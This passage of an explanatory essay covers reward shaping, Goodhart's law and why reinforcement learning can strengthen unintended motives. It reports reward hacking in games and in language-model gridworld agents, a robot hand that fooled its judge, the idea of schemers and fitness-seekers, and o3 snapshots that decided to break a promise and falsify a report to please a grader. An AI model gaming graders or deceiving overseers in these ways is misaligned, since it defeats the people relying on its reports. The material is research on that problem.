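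The incentive was right in all these cases. Montezuma's Revenge offered the same points to DQN, which scored 0, as to the program that scored 18 million, and a finished household task in ALFWorld counted as a success however the researchers distributed the credit for it. Performance improved when researchers changed how the agent found successes or how it learned from them. The earlier failures were therefore failures to learn a skill, and rewriting the reward would have been the wrong fix. We can infer less from them about what the agent was aiming at. A game-playing network that has never received a reward has had no chance to acquire the aim either, whereas a language model told to fetch the key may be trying to fetch it from the first attempt.

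## Proxies put in place of the outcome

When an outcome is too rare to learn from, designers often reward the agent for signs of progress as well, a practice called reward shaping. If the key lies four moves along the key-and-door route, random play picks it up once in 256 attempts on average, far more often than it reaches the goal. A small bonus for picking up the key therefore lets the agent start learning far sooner. Picking up the key is now a proxy, a measurable stand-in for getting through the door, and the bonus can change which policy collects the most reward.

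Suppose the agent can put the key down and pick it up again, each pick-up earns a reward of 0.1, and attempts have no time limit. The discount factor is 0.99 per move. Counting from the first pick-up, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.1 + 0.99⁴ ≈ 1.06. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again collects 0.1 every second move, for a total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03. The agent will therefore never open the door, even if exploration and credit assignment both work perfectly.

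### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward for part of each circle and was not punished for the rest.

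Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the case with simple numbers. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever therefore collects more reward than one that reaches the goal, however large the reward for reaching it.

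The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The aim, as most people understand it, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

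When an agent earns a high reward without achieving what its designers intended, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. The boat had only the game's own score to learn from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the boat's targets as a badly designed shaping reward, but OpenAI's researchers hadn't added the points to speed up learning. Because the boat gets no reward for the goal itself, it is harder to repair than the key-and-door agent, which is rewarded for reaching its goal.

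### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. On top of the ordinary reward, a move from *s* to *s*′ earns

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it returns. Over a rollout through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

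[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [*γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − *γ*Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [*γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − *γ*ᵀ⁻¹Φ(*s*_T₋₁)] = *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The last term also disappears if the potential is set to zero in every state that ends an attempt. In an attempt that never ends, the discount shrinks it to zero. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy because they all begin in the same state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

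For the key-and-door agent, the potential could be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and zero otherwise. Picking up the key then adds 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 to the reward. Dropping it one move later subtracts 0.1, which the discount reduces to 0.099, so the agent no longer gains from the loop. The potential must also be zero once an attempt ends, or the agent would gain by failing with the key in its hand. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of a different form can change the best policy in some environments.

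The theorem concerns the best policy, which a real training run may never find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of what its actions are worth. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess, and a bad guess, such as a high potential in a dead end, can send the agent the wrong way until experience corrects it. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential is the true value function, but a designer who knew that function would hardly need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues used the number of flags collected so far to approximate the value function in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

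The theorem also doesn't help when the original reward is wrong. Adding a potential-based bonus to the CoastRunners score would leave the lagoon as good a place to score as before. Rewarding only the finished task doesn't always avoid this problem, since designers can also misdescribe the finished task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

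### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

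*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a proxy *M* is usually the goal *G* plus some error, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for a favourable error. A developer who trains a hundred versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best test score is selecting for luck as well as skill. If skill and luck are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a version that scores 4 has an expected skill of only 2. The highest scorer is still the best choice, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because one can correct for the expected error. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows.

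In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the usual relationship between the proxy and the outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In reinforcement learning, the proxy may be a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model learns from people's ratings of ordinary answers, but a language model under heavy training may produce answers unlike any of those, and the reward model's scores for them may be poor predictions of what people prefer.

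*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an agent acts on a proxy that doesn't bring about the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no better. The boat's targets also fit this pattern. People who drive the whole course hit many targets, but hitting targets doesn't move a boat around the course.

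The last variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires another agent with goals of its own. It is usually illustrated with the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras to collect the money. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it thought it was grasping the object. The hand could have learned this apparent deception by repeating whatever won approval, without representing the judge at all. Whether the case is causal or adversarial depends on whether a trained policy counts as an agent with goals of its own. The four labels are therefore more useful for finding where the link between proxy and outcome broke than for sorting cases into separate categories.

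### Why a proxy helps before it harms

A bad proxy can look good for much of a training run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies, *η*, is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. A reward function *R* is a direction in the same space, because the expected total reward is *η* · *R*. The points that policies can reach form a flat-walled region, and training moves the policy through it in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

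An agent pursuing a proxy is much like a walker in a fenced field who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. The walker gains ground to the north until they meet the fence. Suppose the fence runs 20 degrees south of east. The walker can then get further north-east only by following the fence in that direction, and every 100 metres along it gains 42 metres to the north-east but loses 34 metres to the north. If the compass had been only 15 degrees off north, the walker would have followed the fence the other way and continued to gain ground to the north.

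In the same way, training on a proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases the true reward at first, as long as training starts inside the region. After that, each wall bends the path, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. With every bend, progress on the proxy slows and the risk of a harmful direction grows. Karwowski and colleagues tested this on mazes, trees and randomly generated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often proxies chosen by real designers fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same rise and fall in language models, and Karwowski and colleagues note that it was milder with larger reward models and more training data.

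The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most *θ*, training should end once the proxy gained per unit of movement drops below sin *θ* times the length of the proxy's direction vector. For a compass that may be 45 degrees off, the threshold is 0.71, so the walker should stop at the fence, because following it gains only 0.42. In the experiments this rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows. The guarantee also fails if the designers underestimate the angle.

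### Rewarding the means

Even a small error in a proxy can be disastrous if it leads an agent to treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0 and occasionally moves to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to a valuable goal state, after which it returns to the common state.

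Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20, and the agent leaves the common state with a probability of 1 in 100 at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, the full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay there, and its true average reward will be −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get.

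Designers can make this mistake without deciding to reward the means. Many systems learn their reward from people who compare short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes that they are judging only what happened during the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps in this way and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it measures how promising a state is instead of how good it is to be there.

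A similar failure occurred in 2018 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. Unlike DQN, it had found a reward, but on the ladder rather than at the key.

The value function is also the ideal potential for Ng and colleagues' method. Rewarding an agent for increases in value and penalizing it for decreases does not change which policy is best, but rewarding it for being in a valuable state can make the worst policy look best.

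Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can't return often to the states people want but can stay in promising ones that are worth little in themselves. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist may earn the most reward by asking for one-minute efforts indefinitely. Their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, though, and they acknowledge that learned rewards in real systems are unlikely to fit their exact definition of the error.

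### Language models in the gridworlds

Most of these cases involve small agents trained from scratch. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for similar cases in language models. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine tiny grid environments that researchers designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. Each has an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward that measures what the designers care about. The two rewards differ in five of the environments. The models saw the grid as text, along with their last four steps, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The prompts described neither the task nor the reward.

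Four models played 100 episodes of each environment, without any training on them. These are the average scores for two of the models in the five environments where the rewards differ:

| Environment | What the hidden reward checks | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoids a forbidden shortcut even when unsupervised | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
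| Tomato Watering | Waters the plants and doesn't just make them look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | Avoids pushing a box where it can't be moved back | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race | Completes laps | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Doesn't avoid or disable an off-switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao read these results as reward hacking that appears without training. The first two rows show large gaps, but the models couldn't have been pursuing a score they hadn't been told about. A model that takes the shortest path will use the shortcut in Absent Supervisor whether or not it is pursuing reward. In Boat Race, where a track has arrow tiles that give reward when the agent crosses them in the right direction, GPT-5-mini ended one episode by stepping on and off a single tile, although it wrote in its reasoning that it was going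 back and forth. But both its scores in that environment were low, and the hidden score was higher than the observed one.

Telling a model what the task was helped only partly. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt asked it to complete laps. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before each move, scored 48.4 without that instruction.

The Thinking version's score of 41.3 in Safe Interruptibility, which looks like the best safety result in the table, came about because the model misidentified a tile. The tile, marked "I", can shut the agent down, and a safe agent shouldn't try to get around it. The model treated it as an item to collect and walked into it, and after the shutdown it inferred that it had picked the item up. It might well behave differently if it identified the tile correctly.

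Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, which was a proxy. After this training, a gap appeared between observed and hidden scores that hadn't been there before. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile, scoring about 22 observed and near 0 hidden. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden.

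They conclude that training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. For the larger models, their figures support a milder conclusion. Before training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had hidden scores of −56 and −63 in Absent Supervisor, so training on the proxy raised their hidden scores a great deal, though it raised their observed scores more. They stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments before the scores had settled, so it is unclear whether the hidden score would eventually have fallen.

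Several fixes failed. Giving separate credit to individual steps made no difference in Absent Supervisor. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and showing the model ten past steps instead of two didn't help either. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, which can be only part of the explanation at most. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, so they settle on it before trying anything safer. But an agent that had explored every path in Absent Supervisor would still prefer the shortcut when nobody was there to punish it. In Boat Race, completing laps earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking an observed score of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got from stepping back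 and forth. With more exploration, the trained models might have discovered the laps, but they would have had little reason to switch.

### Where the comparison with Goodhart's law breaks down

Goodhart's law applies when somebody optimises a proxy for the outcome, so one test of whether the law covers a failure is whether rewarding the outcome itself would have prevented it. By that test, the flipped Lego block, the lagoon and the trained models' shortcut in Absent Supervisor are failures of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which optimising the proxy has to improve the outcome at first and then worsen it. The bicycle and the boat may not meet that definition, since the published accounts don't report that either agent got closer to finishing before it began to circle.

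In two of the gridworlds, by contrast, the observed reward *is* the true reward. In one of these, Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller trained models mistook water for the goal and headed for it. Entering the water ended the episode, and a short episode lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering, so training strengthened the mistake. Reaching the goal would have earned far more under the same reward, so the behavior was not an exploit, though it resembles one. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal.

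In the Distributional Shift environment, which moves the obstacles around, GPT-5-mini averaged −34. In one episode it wrongly reasoned that it was already below a safe gap, and moved up into lava. Smaller models learned the environment well once they trained on its reward. More optimisation fixed the failure, whereas under Goodhart's law it would be expected to make the failure worse.

Getting worse with training doesn't prove that a proxy is bad either. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models became less likely to switch to the hammer, even though they were rewarded for opening the chest. Misplaced credit is also not proof of a bad proxy if it averages out over enough rollouts, as it does for the useless bell. The credit for circling the lagoon would not average out, because the circling did earn the points.

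A better learning algorithm should help an agent that has the right reward but can't yet earn it. If the reward is slightly wrong, however, a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

The off-switch result does not yet belong to either group. Nobody had trained Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the hidden score, so optimising for that score did not cause the misunderstanding. But the hidden score is still a proxy for whether a model will accept being shut down when it knows what is happening. If developers began choosing models by that score, they would favour some that had only misread the tile, and Goodhart's law would then apply to the safety test.

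## What training strengthens: motives and skills

Rewarding the outcome itself removes the proxy, but it doesn't make the agent want the outcome. Training makes the actions in a successful rollout more likely, whatever the agent's reason for taking them, so it strengthens a habit that produced the success. If the agent was trying to reach the goal but failed for lack of skill, training weakens what it did and may also weaken its tendency to try.

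Suppose a language model is learning to repair software and earns a reward of 1 whenever the program really works afterwards. Its rollouts differ in motive and competence:

| Kind of rollout | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the outcome and is skilled | 10% | 1 |
| Cares about the outcome but is unskilled | 30% | 0 |
| Doesn't care but has a habit that works | 20% | 1 |
| Neither cares nor has a working habit | 40% | 0 |

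Under rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates only the successful rollouts. If it imitates them perfectly, its success rate rises from 30% to 100%. But the share of rollouts in which it aims at the outcome falls from 40% to 33%, because it did so in only 10 of every 30 successful rollouts.

The share of caring rollouts fell because only one in four of them succeeded, compared with one in three of the others. If half of the caring rollouts had been skilled, their share would have risen to 50%. Every rollout now earns the same reward, so the model would still care a third of the time however long training continued.

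### The Price equation

The same result follows from a general formula. Let *s* be 1 for a rollout that cares and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *r* be the reward. Their averages are *s̄* = 0.4 and *r̄* = 0.3. Throwing away the failures multiplies the frequency of each rollout by *r*/*r̄*, so failures vanish and successes become 3.33 times as common. The new share of caring rollouts is therefore the average of *sr*/*r̄*, and the change is

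E[*sr*]/*r̄* − *s̄* = (E[*sr*] − *s̄r̄*)/*r̄* = Cov(*s*, *r*)/*r̄*

The covariance Cov(*s*, *r*) is positive if caring and reward tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur apart. Here the agent both cares and succeeds in 10% of rollouts, so the share of rollouts in which it cares changes by (0.10 − 0.4 × 0.3)/0.3 = −0.067, from 40% to 33%.

George Price published the general equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning. They call any measurable property of a model's output or internal activity a trait, and write *T* for its average level. If *ω* is the probability of an output after a training step divided by its probability before, then

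Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The first term covers changes in how often the model produces each output, and the second covers changes in the trait score of the same output. For traits of the text, the second term is zero, because a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For traits measured inside the network, the second term may be nonzero, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

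They say a trait hitchhikes if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

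Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time had almost no effect by the end, which makes sense because guessing on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. The changes the equation gave were within 0.033 of the measured ones.

Following hints is an odd example of a hitchhiker, because following a hint that is usually right produces correct answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to get a fox selected. It is closer to the habit in the software example, which earns reward without concern for the outcome. The researchers' simulation better separates hitchhiking traits from habits that earn reward. They gave each of 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality. Although the trait had no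 effect on reward, it became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school maths problems. Features that had been more active in correct answers than in wrong ones before training generally became more active, and features that had been more active in wrong answers generally became less active. The correlation between the equation's estimates and the measured changes was 0.98.

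This close fit is expected, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and must hold apart from sampling error. Computing *ω* also requires the model from both before and after the training step. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and does not forecast a training run. It does show that a correct reward does not guarantee that the intended motive will become more common, because the motive must also correlate with success.

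### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained with policy-gradient methods will not usually come to want reward above all else, even though the desire for reward seems bound to go together with receiving it. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

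Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, the computations in its network are about rubbish, the bin and its own movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot finds out that pressing the button changes its network. It could press the button itself, but no reward has ever strengthened a decision to do that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish might even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

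Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without making them want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot works in a blue room, blue walls accompany every reward, but nobody expects it to start wanting blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

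Another objection comes from theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, provided the agent explores enough. If taking drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such an algorithm would end up sending the agent there, but only if the agent had explored enough to discover this. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. An agent that never finds a reward doesn't learn to seek it, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't come to crave it.

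Turner admits that some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and expects reward to be a secondary motive in capable agents. The essay also describes how reward could become the main motive. If somebody eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and the person then acts for the sake of reward a little more often.

Two qualifications in Turner's essay have become more important since 2022. The first is that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, while strengthening each task's own habits only within that task. The second is that starting from a pretrained language model, as agents now usually do, would matter in ways the essay hadn't analysed. A language model may have read about graders and reward hacking before its first rollout, so it can think about its grader from the beginning, whereas the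 rubbish robot had to discover the button first. If such thoughts accompany success, the mechanism Turner described will strengthen them.

### Predicting motives from behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris developed their behavioural selection model at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The model predicts whether a motive will survive training from what an agent with that motive would do and how much reward that would earn. *Physics of RL* (2026) condenses the model to the rule that a cognitive pattern becomes more common during training if it correlates with high reward. This rule is the first term of the Price equation, with a motive as the trait.

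The rule excludes many motives. For example, a software agent that wanted to spend as long as possible on each repair would do badly if it ran out of time, so training would make that motive rarer. But several very different motives can earn full reward. The agent may want working software or the grader's approval. It may also have its own long-term plan and cooperate during training only so that nobody changes its aims. Researchers call this last kind of agent a schemer.

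Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a fitness-seeker as a model that aims at whatever makes training favour it, such as reward. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every situation, so successes in many tasks might strengthen that goal. A schemer also needs the thought that it should stop seeking fitness if fitness-seeking no longer serves its long-term goal. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this thought might fade if the model never uses it in training, which would leave an ordinary fitness-seeker. Reward alone would not force that change as long as the extra thought did not lower the model's reward.

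Both Turner's argument and the behavioural selection model leave open which of several equally successful motives an agent will end up with.

### When two motives earn the same reward

A motive that was more common before training has an advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a policy that chooses among a few options, each with its own adjustable parameter. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, training changes its parameter in proportion to

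*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Each update changes an option's parameter by the option's probability times its advantage. Probability matters because training can strengthen an option only when the model tries it. In the software example, both successful kinds of rollout have an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but the habit's parameter rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and that of caring and skilled rollouts by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The habit's two-to-one lead therefore grows, whereas discarding the failures would only preserve it. Geodesic proves that the lead keeps growing throughout training. Luck can also create a lead. When two equally good options started out equally common and training used small samples, some runs ended up strongly favouring one and some the other.

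Training can at first favour a behaviour that earns less reward if the model already uses it much more often. Suppose that honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average because some problems are too hard, that cheating always earns 1, and that failed attempts earn nothing. If a model begins with 30% honest attempts and 5% cheating, the average reward is 0.29. The parameter for honest attempts rises by 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 and the one for cheating by 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036, so the model increasingly favours honest attempts over cheating. Once the model is honest 90% of the time and cheats the other 10%, the average reward is 0.82. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so the model shifts towards cheating.

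Geodesic then applied the same mathematics to two motives. One led to the intended behaviour both in training and in new situations, the other only in training. Three training runs started with these motives in different proportions and had identical success rates throughout. In the new situations, only the run that had started with more of the first motive behaved well. Geodesic stresses in the post that toy models don't prove that language models work this way, and the experiment it cites in support used models that researchers had deliberately built as mixtures.

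More fundamentally, reward can't reinforce a motive the model never acts on. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore treats motives, like actions, as something a model explores.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent's skill can carry over to a new setting even when the intended aim does not. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a small agent to play it, rewarding the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin on its way to the end.

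This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent was skilled but had the wrong aim, the reverse of the rollouts in which the agent aimed at the outcome but lacked the skill. The reward was correct, since only agents that reached the coin received it. But in training, running right and seeking the coin led to exactly the same reward, so the covariance between the intended motive and reward was zero.

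Placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels would make the covariance positive. Suppose half of an agent's rollouts seek the coin and half run right, and that running right misses the coin in one level in ten. The average reward is 0.95, and one round of discarding failures raises the share of coin-seeking rollouts from 50% to 0.5/0.95 = 52.6%. After ten rounds the share is 74%. Even a small number of such levels can therefore have a large effect, provided the agent sometimes seeks the coin to begin with.

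Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work against an agent that seeks reward. Such an agent would go to the coin wherever it was, because the reward is there. It would behave differently from a coin-seeker only when the grader made a mistake or when the agent believed nobody was grading it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Varied training can even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks and succeeds ten times in each. In every task, nine successes come from a habit that works only there, and one comes from a rollout in which the model thought about what the grader wanted. Training then strengthens each local habit nine times, but it strengthens thinking about the grader 100 times if the effect of each success carries over fully to the other tasks. Even if only about 8% of the effect carried over, thinking about the grader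 would be strengthened as much as each local habit.

*Physics of RL* turned this idea into a mathematical model. In each training environment, the agent has some probability of reasoning about reward, a success rate when it does, and another success rate when it relies on local skill. Each kind of skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it, and improvements carry over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't catch up in time. It can also become dominant from an equal start if it improves much faster.

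Adding environments speeds up the strengthening of motives and skills that carry over between them. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage in skill, it becomes dominant once there are enough environments, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with environments of varying difficulty and similarity gave the same general result, as long as reward-seeking was more successful on average and carried over at least as well as local skills.

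The result depends heavily on those two assumptions. One commenter on the post objected that thinking about the grader takes extra effort, and that it shouldn't spread if it only works by drawing on local skills the agent has to learn anyway. The model leaves this out, because in it, getting better at the task directly doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts at all. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A sincere wish to do what the user asked would carry over too. Variety would favour reward-seeking over that wish only if the grader rewarded something other than what the user asked for often enough, or if thinking about the grader were a better way to work out what to do.

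The essay advises against taking the details too seriously, and proposes testing its model on language models in which researchers can set the skills and the amount of transfer. Its notion of reward-seeking also covers both good and bad behaviour, since an agent that asks itself what a good grader would reward may behave well.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research moved from toy models to measurement in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want developers to be able to find and remove the pressure behind an unwanted trait. The framework also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even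 when total computation stays the same.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The experiment on broken promises with snapshots of o3 was part of a larger study of whether reward-seeking grows during training. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they had to change only those beliefs.

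The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences as background knowledge, because a capable model might have disbelieved a statement in the prompt or recognised it as a test. For each belief, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The documents covered what the grader and others preferred but left out how AI models had responded, since the model might simply have imitated those responses.

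Changing only the belief about the grader turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers had seen this in earlier tests. This is why the documents set two parties against each other, in opposite directions for the two copies. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour that its grader prefers, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy shows that same behaviour when its grader opposes it, the measure is

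Δ = log[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The formula uses logarithms because a behaviour that is already very common or very rare has little room to change. Δ is 4.2 for the late snapshot, whose promise-breaking rates are 87% and 9%, and 0.7 for the early snapshot.

Most of the study used choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws that the model should have little reason to care about. Before turning to o3, the researchers tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three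 of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing leaning towards the grader, which its training had to overcome.

They then tested four snapshots from o3's training run, retraining 36 copies of each to cover every combination of parties, styles and directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the task with the promise, but it was smaller on two other sets of tasks, where the evidence was mixed.

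The honesty result also held in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report. The late snapshot's behaviour again depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one selected transcript about the promise, the model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it.

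A later snapshot might have scored higher only because it absorbed the documents better, or because it reasoned for longer and so had more chances to remember them. The researchers examined both explanations and found that neither accounted for the increase. They also measured models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. In one comparison of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

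These results are the best evidence so far that training can strengthen reward as a motive, and they count against a confident reading of Turner's forecast. They don't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the late snapshot was finishing a task that it believed the grader would reward, and nobody offered it reward without the task. The o3 snapshots also came from a run without safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave.

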